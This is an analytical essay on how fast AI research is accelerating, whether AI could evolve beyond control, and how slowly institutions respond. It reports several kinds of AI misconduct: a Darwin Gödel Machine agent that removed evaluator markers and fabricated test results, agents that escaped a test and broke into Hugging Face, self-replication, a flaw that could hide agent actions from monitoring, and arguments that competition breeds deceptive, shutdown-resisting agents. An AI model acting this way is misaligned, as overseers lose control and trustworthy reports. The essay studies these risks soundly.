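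A straight line might seem to contradict METR's exponential curve, but the difference comes from the scale. On an index of this kind, each additional point multiplies the odds of solving a given problem by the same factor. Suppose that five points triple the odds. A system with one success for every three failures, a 25% success rate, would then improve as follows:

25% → 50% → 75% → 90% → 96%

At every step, the index rises by five points and the odds triple, while the gains in percentage points shrink from 25 to 6. The same progress therefore looks linear when plotted as the index, exponential as odds and slowing as percentages.

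The two series agree reasonably well when converted to a common scale. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the time horizon doubled 5.9 times, or once for every 4.1 points. At 14 points a year, that would be a doubling every three and a half months. This ratio may not hold for later models. Still, it would be odd to cite the index's straight line as evidence that AI progress is modest, or the time horizon's exponential curve as evidence that it is explosive. An acceleration would appear as a change in slope on a single scale.

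### Chips, algorithms and researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation used by evolution and now works at METR, separates the causes of progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She uses effective compute as her measure of capability and writes it as a product:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

Training compute grows when companies buy more and better chips. The compute multipliers are better algorithms, and finding them requires researchers to come up with ideas and test them, and computation to run the experiments. AI can now do some of the researchers' work.

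The money for chips increasingly comes from customers. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the two factors. Call these c for training compute and a for algorithms. To double overall progress while compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to grow at 2(c + a) − c, or

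(c + 2a) / a = 2 + c/a

times their old rate. If compute and algorithms contributed equally at first, research has to go three times as fast. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, it has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gets the same range, and widens it to between two and three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and that progress depends on the square root of each. On that assumption, labour must rise fourfold to double the pace of discovery with the same computers, and ninefold to triple it. An overall doubling caused by AI would therefore imply that AI multiplies researchers' output by roughly four to nine.

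### Anthropic's faster year

To look for such a speed-up, a small team from METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence the team found most informative.

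The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall judgement was that the pace had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, although the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old pace.

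Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate the improvement in messier work.

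Epoch's public index shows no doubling over the same period, probably partly because METR saw models the public has not. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that without these models, someone could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 before METR added the newer models.

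If companies wait longer to release their best models, public tests will lag further behind the best models that exist. An outsider in September 2026 could have followed every published benchmark and still missed the steepest part of Anthropic's curve. However, the figure of 1.4 suggests that some of the acceleration is one company overtaking its competitors, which is less alarming than if the industry had doubled its speed.

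METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more compute, but it had been adding more all along. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing research work. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than 2 times.

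### Is the improvement feeding on itself?

Good's argument about an intelligence explosion requires that AI do a large share of AI research and that each improvement in AI continue to speed up the next. The leading companies are clearly on their way to meeting the first requirement.

Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Inc. Russia, summarising a letter from the AI Security Institute, adds that AI was already substantially involved in more than 90% of the company's research. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). At OpenAI's public prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the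 researchers' pay, excluding shares.

All of these numbers measure activity, and they come from the companies. Anthropic's June paper reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Cotra notes that 12 is close to the roughly tenfold boost her own reasoning requires, but the polls are weak evidence and her reasoning is a rough model, so their agreement adds little support to either.

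The scores began to rise faster around October 2025, and four months later Claude was still leading less than 1% of the work. This timing doesn't fit the explanation that progress doubled because AI had taken over the research. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It thinks AI has since become the main cause, but the reasons are among the material Anthropic redacted. Engineers were already merging far more code, so AI may have contributed a lot as an assistant before it led any of the work.

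Between February and August, the amount of work AI did rose steeply, yet nobody outside Anthropic can see a second change in slope. One possible explanation is diminishing returns. Suppose ideas become harder to find, so that research effort had to double every year to keep progress steady. At twice the old pace, a company uses up two years' worth of the easier ideas in one year, so its effort must now grow fourfold every year. If hiring and new computers still provide only a doubling, the boost from AI must also double every year. Such a company would report rapidly growing AI labour but a constant rate of progress. Cotra uses the same reasoning to raise her estimate of the boost from between four and nine to about ten.

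If AI labour grows faster than the problems get harder, progress speeds up again. The possible outcomes are far apart:

- If the pace returned to its old level after one fast year, three years would bring four years' worth of progress.
- At a steady double pace, they would bring six.
- If the pace doubled each year, from two to four to eight, they would bring 14.

A single fast year is compatible with all of these. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extends Anthropic's own automation figures and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI risk researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast was too low, which makes slow forecasts less credible but doesn't show that the fastest ones are right.

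METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI speeds up the company's research but that it is hard to know exactly how much.

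### When does fast count as a warning?

Anthropic's safety policy, in the version effective from July 2026, requires extra precautions once progress reaches twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

METR partly agreed with that conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It also said the public report understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small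 employee survey.

By November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's public report. They disagree by only a few months, but at double speed, twice as much progress happens in those months as before. The disagreement also shows that the turning point is hard to recognise, since even after most of a year, a company with all the data had trouble deciding whether the pace of its own progress had doubled.

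On 29 November, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. He said the Institute believed, though it was not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

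The letter is weaker evidence than its publicity suggests. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the Institute expects that automated research could speed up AI considerably as early as 2027, but admits that it doesn't know when or by how much. Many of the letter's figures are internal estimates from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not independently confirm what those companies report. The Institute's cyber tests are a separate measurement and do show faster progress, but they cannot establish the cause.

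The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a background paper of 30 November, distinguishes the automation of AI research from recursive self-improvement, two ideas that news coverage tended to merge. Automation is already happening, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Recursive self-improvement, as the Institute uses the term, would require no human intervention. If METR's estimate of the causes is right, recursive self-improvement in a looser sense that allows human involvement is already under way at Anthropic.

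### Power, chips and waiting for experiments

An AI researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose people spend five weeks of a project thinking, programming and interpreting results, and computers spend another five running the experiments. If AI makes the human part ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks instead of ten, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the human part took no time, the project would only be twice as fast.

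Under Cotra's square-root assumption, the same tenfold increase in labour makes research 3.2 times as fast, and the speed-up has no upper limit as labour grows. The two calculations differ in whether they assume extra thought can replace experiments. A team with unlimited time to think might choose its experiments better, run smaller ones, or catch faulty runs sooner. It would probably still need experiments, because nobody can reliably predict how a new training method will behave in a large model. Research on algorithms therefore seems likely to fall between the two cases, but the published evidence doesn't show where.

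METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis. The AI Security Institute lists three things that could slow AI progress: shortages of computing power, shortages of new training data, and AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

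Power stations and chip factories take longer to build than software. If the computation for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, and chips do 40% more work per watt each year, the electricity needed grows by a factor of 4 / 1.4, or about 2.9, a year. A company that needs one gigawatt today, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need about 23 gigawatts in three years, something like two-thirds of Britain's average electricity demand. The growth in training compute must therefore slow at some point, and companies could run out of money before they run out of electricity.

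This would slow progress less than it would have a few years ago. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and research on algorithms now runs three times as fast, overall progress would still be 1.5 times as fast as before with no growth in training compute. But a company short of chips for training is also short of chips for experiments, and running automated researchers leaves even fewer chips for testing their ideas.

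## Whether AI systems could themselves evolve beyond control

Natural selection can act on anything that leaves copies, if the copies inherit differences and some of those differences lead to more copies. Software can meet these conditions just as bacteria can. People might then face machines that change at the speed of engineering and, like bacteria under antibiotics, get better at surviving attempts to remove them.

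Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels argue in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026) that AI systems could soon evolve beyond control. They call AI evolvable when its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think this threshold may matter more than human-level intelligence, because a simple organism can harm a much more intelligent one. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

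### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways in which AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and which variants to copy, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody makes these decisions, and the variants that are best at spreading become common whether or not they are useful to people.

Tierra, a digital ecosystem that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, gives an idea of what happens in the second case. Ray filled it with small programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. The neighbours evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites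 appeared. Some programs began to cooperate, but cheats then invaded them. Ray had not programmed or rewarded any of these behaviours.

Müller and colleagues think selfish behaviour normally results wherever copying, inheritance, variation and selection occur together in an ecosystem. Tierra, Ray's simulation of evolving programs, supports this view. But its programs were tiny and ran only inside the simulation, so they are poor evidence of how capable an evolved program could become.

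### Where the speed would come from

An AI system could change without waiting for random mutations. It could pass on what it has learned, which is known as Lamarckian inheritance. It could also take over finished parts, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from their neighbours. Developers already change a model's behaviour by adding small sets of numbers called adapters, and they merge models by combining their numbers. An AI system could also design its own changes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes how a language model might predict which function it needs in order to spread, then find code that provides it.

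The pace would also depend on generation time. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. A billion generations in 80 years means a new one every two and a half seconds. That is long enough to edit a language model's prompt (its written instructions), but far too short to train a large model. At one new model every four months, 80 years would bring only 240 generations. Very fast evolution is therefore much more likely in the prompts, memories, tools and adapters around a model than in the model itself. The model's abilities would limit what changes to these parts could achieve.

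### Competition and selfish systems

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expects natural selection to shape AI even while people still choose which systems to use. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit the differences. AI systems differ too, and companies copy the ones that work well and drop the rest.

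Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells them only not to get caught. The second company's agents may seldom break the law, but they can when it is profitable. They do slightly better, so other companies copy them. Competition also weakens supervision. Managers check an agent's work carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months, and stop checking because it costs money. Hendrycks expects the most influential agents to end up deceiving people, seeking power and resisting deactivation, although nobody intended to build them that way. One careful developer could not prevent this, because less careful ones would outcompete it.

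The argument is weakest where it moves from ruthless agents to selfish ones. The agents in the example break the law for their owner's profit. An owner who noticed an agent keeping the profit for itself would soon replace it. Competition between companies therefore favours agents that serve companies, and Hendrycks has to explain why owners would stop noticing or stop being able to act. He suggests that clever agents would talk their supervisors out of using the off switch, or make themselves essential to power grids and financial systems. That is a serious worry, but it rests much more on the agents' intelligence and on human dependence, as in Butler's story of the servant who becomes the master, than on natural selection.

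### AI as a domestic animal

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in 2025 with *The Selfish Machine?*, arguing that a process can meet Lewontin's three conditions and still be very unlike evolution in the wild. In typical natural selection, traits pass from parents to offspring and change in small steps that nobody plans. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once and can partly foresee what a change will do.

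These are largely the same features that make Müller and colleagues expect fast evolution. Both sides can be right, because design speeds up change and also makes the result depend more on what the designer wants. That is reassuring while people do the designing, but if AI systems design their successors, much depends on what those systems are trying to achieve. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside a separate argument, instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to preserve itself and gain resources.

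Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals. Breeders rarely breed dogs that attack people, so competition among dogs for a place in human homes has not made them more dangerous to their owners. On this view, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* classes house cats as only partly domesticated because most of them roam unsupervised and find their own mates. AI companies and their customers likewise favour helpful, obedient systems, and developers retrain models that misbehave. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

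### Two systems that breed software

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores programs. Language models propose changes, AlphaEvolve tests the resulting programs, and the best ones become parents of the next. A search needs thousands of proposed changes.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, which goes back to Volker Strassen's work in 1969, needs 49. AlphaEvolve also produced a scheduling rule that DeepMind said recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average. It made a very small improvement to the development of AI itself by speeding up one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

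The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described the same month, breeds coding agents that rewrite their own code. It picks a parent from an archive, has it produce a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but the archive also keeps weaker ones because their descendants may prove useful. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 rounds over about two weeks, roughly one new agent every four hours. The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agents' instructions, tools and working methods evolved, but the underlying language model stayed the same.

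This system also produced the agent in Lo and Zhao's warning, which removed its evaluators' markers to get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues had noticed agents claiming to have run tests they never ran, and were trying to evolve agents that did not do this. The agent that removed the markers kept fabricating results, which the researchers discovered because they had a record of every change.

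Müller and colleagues think methods like this are becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that people chose the benchmarks, which largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right that this is breeding. The cheating variant never left the laboratory, and nobody had to use it, but it shows how easily breeders can select for a trait they didn't intend.

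### Can breeders lose control?

Müller and colleagues reject the comparison with livestock because farmers select for traits such as milk yield or fruit size, which don't help a plant or animal escape human control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry answers that programmers have been making chess computers stronger for decades, and they are as easy to control as ever. The example is good evidence that skill does not automatically bring a desire to dominate. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so it is weak evidence about systems whose skills include programming and persuasion.

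The disagreement depends on how capability and controllability are correlated among variants of a system, and on whether the effects of selection accumulate. Suppose a developer makes ten variants and keeps the most capable one, which on average is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in capability. If the correlation is −0.2, the chosen variant will be about 0.31 standard deviations less controllable than average. If each new set of variants inherits this reduction and varies as much as the last, ten rounds would lower controllability by about three standard deviations.

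Now let the developer add the result of a controllability test to the score, with weight w. If r is the correlation between the test result and real controllability, then

change in controllability per round is proportional to w × r − 0.2

With a perfect test, r is 1, and any weight above 0.2 makes the systems more controllable each round. This supports Boudry's view, because a developer who cares even moderately about control can keep it. If r is 0.5, the weight must exceed 0.4. If the test result is unrelated to how the system behaves in use, no weight is large enough.

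Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, doubt that the tests will be good enough. Developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and rare catastrophic failures seldom show up in tests. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 1% chance of failing during 1,000 trials, but would fail about ten times a day if used a million times daily. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders selected dogs by their behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. However, those breeders met rare failures one animal at a time, and a dangerous dog could not be quickly copied in large numbers as an AI system can.

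The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that models already show deceptive skill and hidden triggers that persist through ordinary safety measures. Boudry argues that this only looks like deception. In his view, models produce deceptive text where a story calls for it because they learn from human writing, and misleading people does not help them leave more descendants. Boudry may be right about the cause, but misleading answers lower r whether or not the model gains anything from them, so a developer who relies on tests still has the same problem.

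### How close is it?

In *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary published in PNAS in July 2026, Boudry granted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thought the April paper overstated how close it was. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies.

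This sounds stronger than the April paper's claim, as reported by The Brighter Side of News, that known agents were not capable of full self-replication. One of the experiments dates from 2025, so the difference probably lies partly in what counts as full self-replication. Copying files to another computer is a much smaller achievement than continuing to run and spread for months while people try to prevent it. According to the reply, the copying did not result from evolution, but the ability to copy could open the way to an ecosystem.

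Müller and colleagues also argue that, when society could collapse, governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution can itself do harm. His example is the European countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides disagree less in practice than his objection suggests.

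### After an escape

Incomplete control favours the variants best able to survive it. Suppose a monthly clean-up deletes 99% of the copies of a feral program, and the survivors multiply 50-fold before the next one. The population would then halve every month. But suppose one copy in a million is initially a variant with a 10% survival rate, so the variant grows fivefold each month. For six months the clean-up seems to be working, as the total falls to about a thirtieth of what it was. By then, half of the remaining copies are the variant. Three months later, there are about twice as many copies as at the start.

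If there had been only 1,000 copies at the start, they would almost certainly not have included the hardier variant, and the clean-up would probably have eliminated every copy within a year. Early action therefore matters a great deal, as it does with antibiotic resistance.

Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to stamp out, but he expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. He argues that computer viruses have circulated for decades without disaster, and that parasites and predators rarely wipe out their hosts or prey. The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks, because most of them copy themselves without mutating, and Boudry and Friederich themselves list them as a marginal case of evolution. Defenders have mostly faced new designs only as fast as human programmers could write them. Boudry also mentions that human hunters, unlike most predators, drove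 several species of large animals to extinction. He replies that those animals had no intelligent defenders, whereas people would have well-behaved AI systems to hunt the feral ones.

### Humans and AI as one organism

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider a different outcome. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they argue that humans and AI could come to depend on each other so closely that selection acts on the combination. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, compares this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells, and describes the idea as still speculative. Biologists call such events major evolutionary transitions. Müller and colleagues also think AI might bring one about, but in their version AI could replace or dominate people.

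Selection can act on a human and an AI system as a unit only if the two are inherited together. In Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, parents pass on the contents of their AI devices to their children. Families with a helpful combination might then have more children, who would inherit both parts.

Such a unit would evolve slowly, because its generations would last about 25 years. If a company replaced the software every year, a child would also lose most of what it had inherited long before having children, so selection would have little effect. Mutual dependence could grow much faster, because people can come to rely on AI within a few years without any evolution. Butler's argument about control requires only that reliance.

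### Who controls copying?

The dispute is about who controls copying. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve into humanity's successors unless they can replicate without any human intervention and keep getting better at it.

Many cases fall between that and a laboratory breeding programme. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, change and pass on. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry, since users may favour addictive systems and attackers may favour harmful ones. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs without any central plan. They differ mostly over the label here, because both expect harmful variants to spread when somebody wants them. A harder case is an AI companion that people keep because it has made them attached to it.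 They choose to keep it, but it succeeds by affecting their judgement.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI systems for five properties:

- They can create new instances of themselves.
- Changes to their prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- Something generates variation, such as rewriting or merging.
- Rewards, benchmarks, markets or the need to survive favour some variants.
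- They can act on the outside world, for example through browsers or cloud computers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine meets at least the middle three items on the checklist, yet people controlled it throughout. The checklist can therefore identify a system that can evolve, but it does not distinguish controlled breeding from an uncontrolled ecosystem. An inspector would also have to find out whether people can still stop the copying. Rana and Singh's proposals for revocable agents, shutdown tests and records of each system's ancestry would help.

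Evidence for an ecosystem would be a line of AI agents that kept spreading although nobody wanted it to, with later versions better at spreading than earlier ones. A single escape is not enough. A commenter on Boudry's essay cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a serious loss of control, but it involved no known inheritance or selection over generations. Boudry's view would gain support if models stayed as controllable, or became more so, as they grew more capable. This would have to hold in real use as well as in tests, and include the versions that users modify themselves.

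Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI. Such control is no longer possible over models that anyone can already download. But running a large model still takes chips and electricity, which people supply for now.

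## How quickly people and institutions respond

As long as people supply the chips and electricity, they can in principle cut off a model that causes harm. But someone first has to notice the harm, trace it to its source and decide to act. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that fast machines may not leave enough time for this.

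### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener objected to the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He granted that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but argued that the machine may finish its task before they do, and then their criticism comes too late. This can happen whenever a machine is faster than its operators, even if it is no more intelligent than they are.

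He gave the example of a driver who reacts so late that the car has already hit a wall. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 21 metres before the driver touches the brake, and a car at 100 travels 42 metres. Human nerves are no faster than they were before cars existed, but people can drive at 100 because they keep their distance, obey speed limits and build cars that brake automatically.

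Wiener thought that a lack of information could be as dangerous as a lack of strength. People with ataxia may have healthy muscles, but they cannot stand if they cannot sense where their limbs are. Similarly, someone with a working off switch "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". A factory owner who programs a bottling plant for maximum output could go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

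In the bottle factory, each day of delay adds one day's output to the loss. Delay does far more damage when the harm multiplies. If a program doubled its number of copies every hour and never ran out of computers, responding a day late would mean dealing with nearly 17 million times as many copies.

Wiener's evidence included IBM's checkers programs, which could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's best-known checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's rules.

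Arthur Samuel's reply to Wiener answers the fear that machines might come to want power, but not the point about delay. A car has no will, and the bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do, yet people can still react too late to stop either one. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes press coverage that presented Wiener as a new, better-educated Samuel Butler, which may explain why Arthur Samuel concentrated on the fear of machines wanting power.

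In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". In another draft of the same comments, he wrote that recent developments in computing would have made those fears much greater. He also pointed out that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined in 1952 still did not fully exist. Because so little automation was in place, thirty years without a disaster were a weak test of Wiener's fears.

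### Nine days in July

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main activity began on 8 July and peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI.

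Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI began investigating what looked like a separate problem inside its own systems on 19 July. When it asked Hugging Face for help the next day, the two companies realised they were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

OpenAI was running the test and could have stopped the agents at any time, so its problem was the one Wiener compared to ataxia. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports signs of trouble well before the attack. OpenAI conceded in August that, in hindsight, some of those signs could have led to an earlier response.

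Understanding the attack took longer than discovering it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed the week from 7 to 13 July and identified 1,200 agents that had sent one another 70,000 messages, an average of one every nine seconds. A person reading one message a minute would need 146 eight-hour days to read them all. The review appeared on 26 August, six weeks after the attack ended.

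Governments can take even longer to learn of an incident. In another case, an AI system gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government received a report of it on 10 September, 12 weeks later.

The table compares several delays with the pace of AI. The last two columns show each delay divided by METR's doubling time for the time horizon, which is 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024.

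| From | To | Days | Doublings at 196 days | Doublings at 89 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak of the attack on Hugging Face begins, 11 July 2026 | OpenAI discovers its agents' part, 20 July | 9 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| OpenAI's discovery, 20 July | News that OpenAI is slowing its training, 18 August | 29 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Access to Medicare, 18 June | Report to the Australian government, 10 September | 84 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
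| White House accord with AI companies, 29 September | Deadline for hiring external auditors, 31 December | 93 | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Proposal for the EU's AI Act, 21 April 2021 | Power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, 2 August 2026 | 1,929 | 9.8 | – |

The last row has no figure for the 89-day rate because most of that period came before AI progress sped up.

Even at the faster rate, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete grows by only about 7% in nine days. OpenAI's delay was therefore dangerous because of what agents could do in that time, not because they improved during it. Over the 12 weeks of the Medicare delay, that length would have almost doubled. Officials who start investigating an incident that old may be studying a system that its developer has already replaced.

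### Learning from one incident to the next

OpenAI acted faster the next time a model escaped. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

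During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. People therefore used fast machines to speed up their own repairs without any change to the human brain.

Outsiders can do little to check how well this worked. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised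 activity by its agents.

Even short tasks can be delayed for months. One of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising that it was a security problem, and they did not release a new version at the time. The software that people were running remained vulnerable for months after the correction.

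### Five years to write and enforce a law

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched 19 months later. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them, for example with fines.

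At the time of the proposal, the longest time horizon in METR's series was GPT-3's 9 seconds. By August 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. That is at least 12.6 doublings, more than the 9.8 in the table, partly because progress sped up over that period.

Negotiation took only about half of the five years. The rest consisted of waiting periods that legislators chose to give companies and regulators time to prepare. A government could shorten these periods, but it would risk enforcing rules before anyone knew how to follow them.

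Counting doublings also exaggerates how quickly a law goes out of date, because a law can apply to later technology, as a speed limit applies to new cars. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. On Epoch's estimates, this covers GPT-4 and also Grok 4, which did not exist when legislators agreed on the text. The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law, and may need to because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

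### Stopping a market in five seconds

Financial regulators have already had to control machines that act much faster than people. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. In a joint report that September, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that the price of the most heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. In the final seconds of the fall, high-speed trading programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

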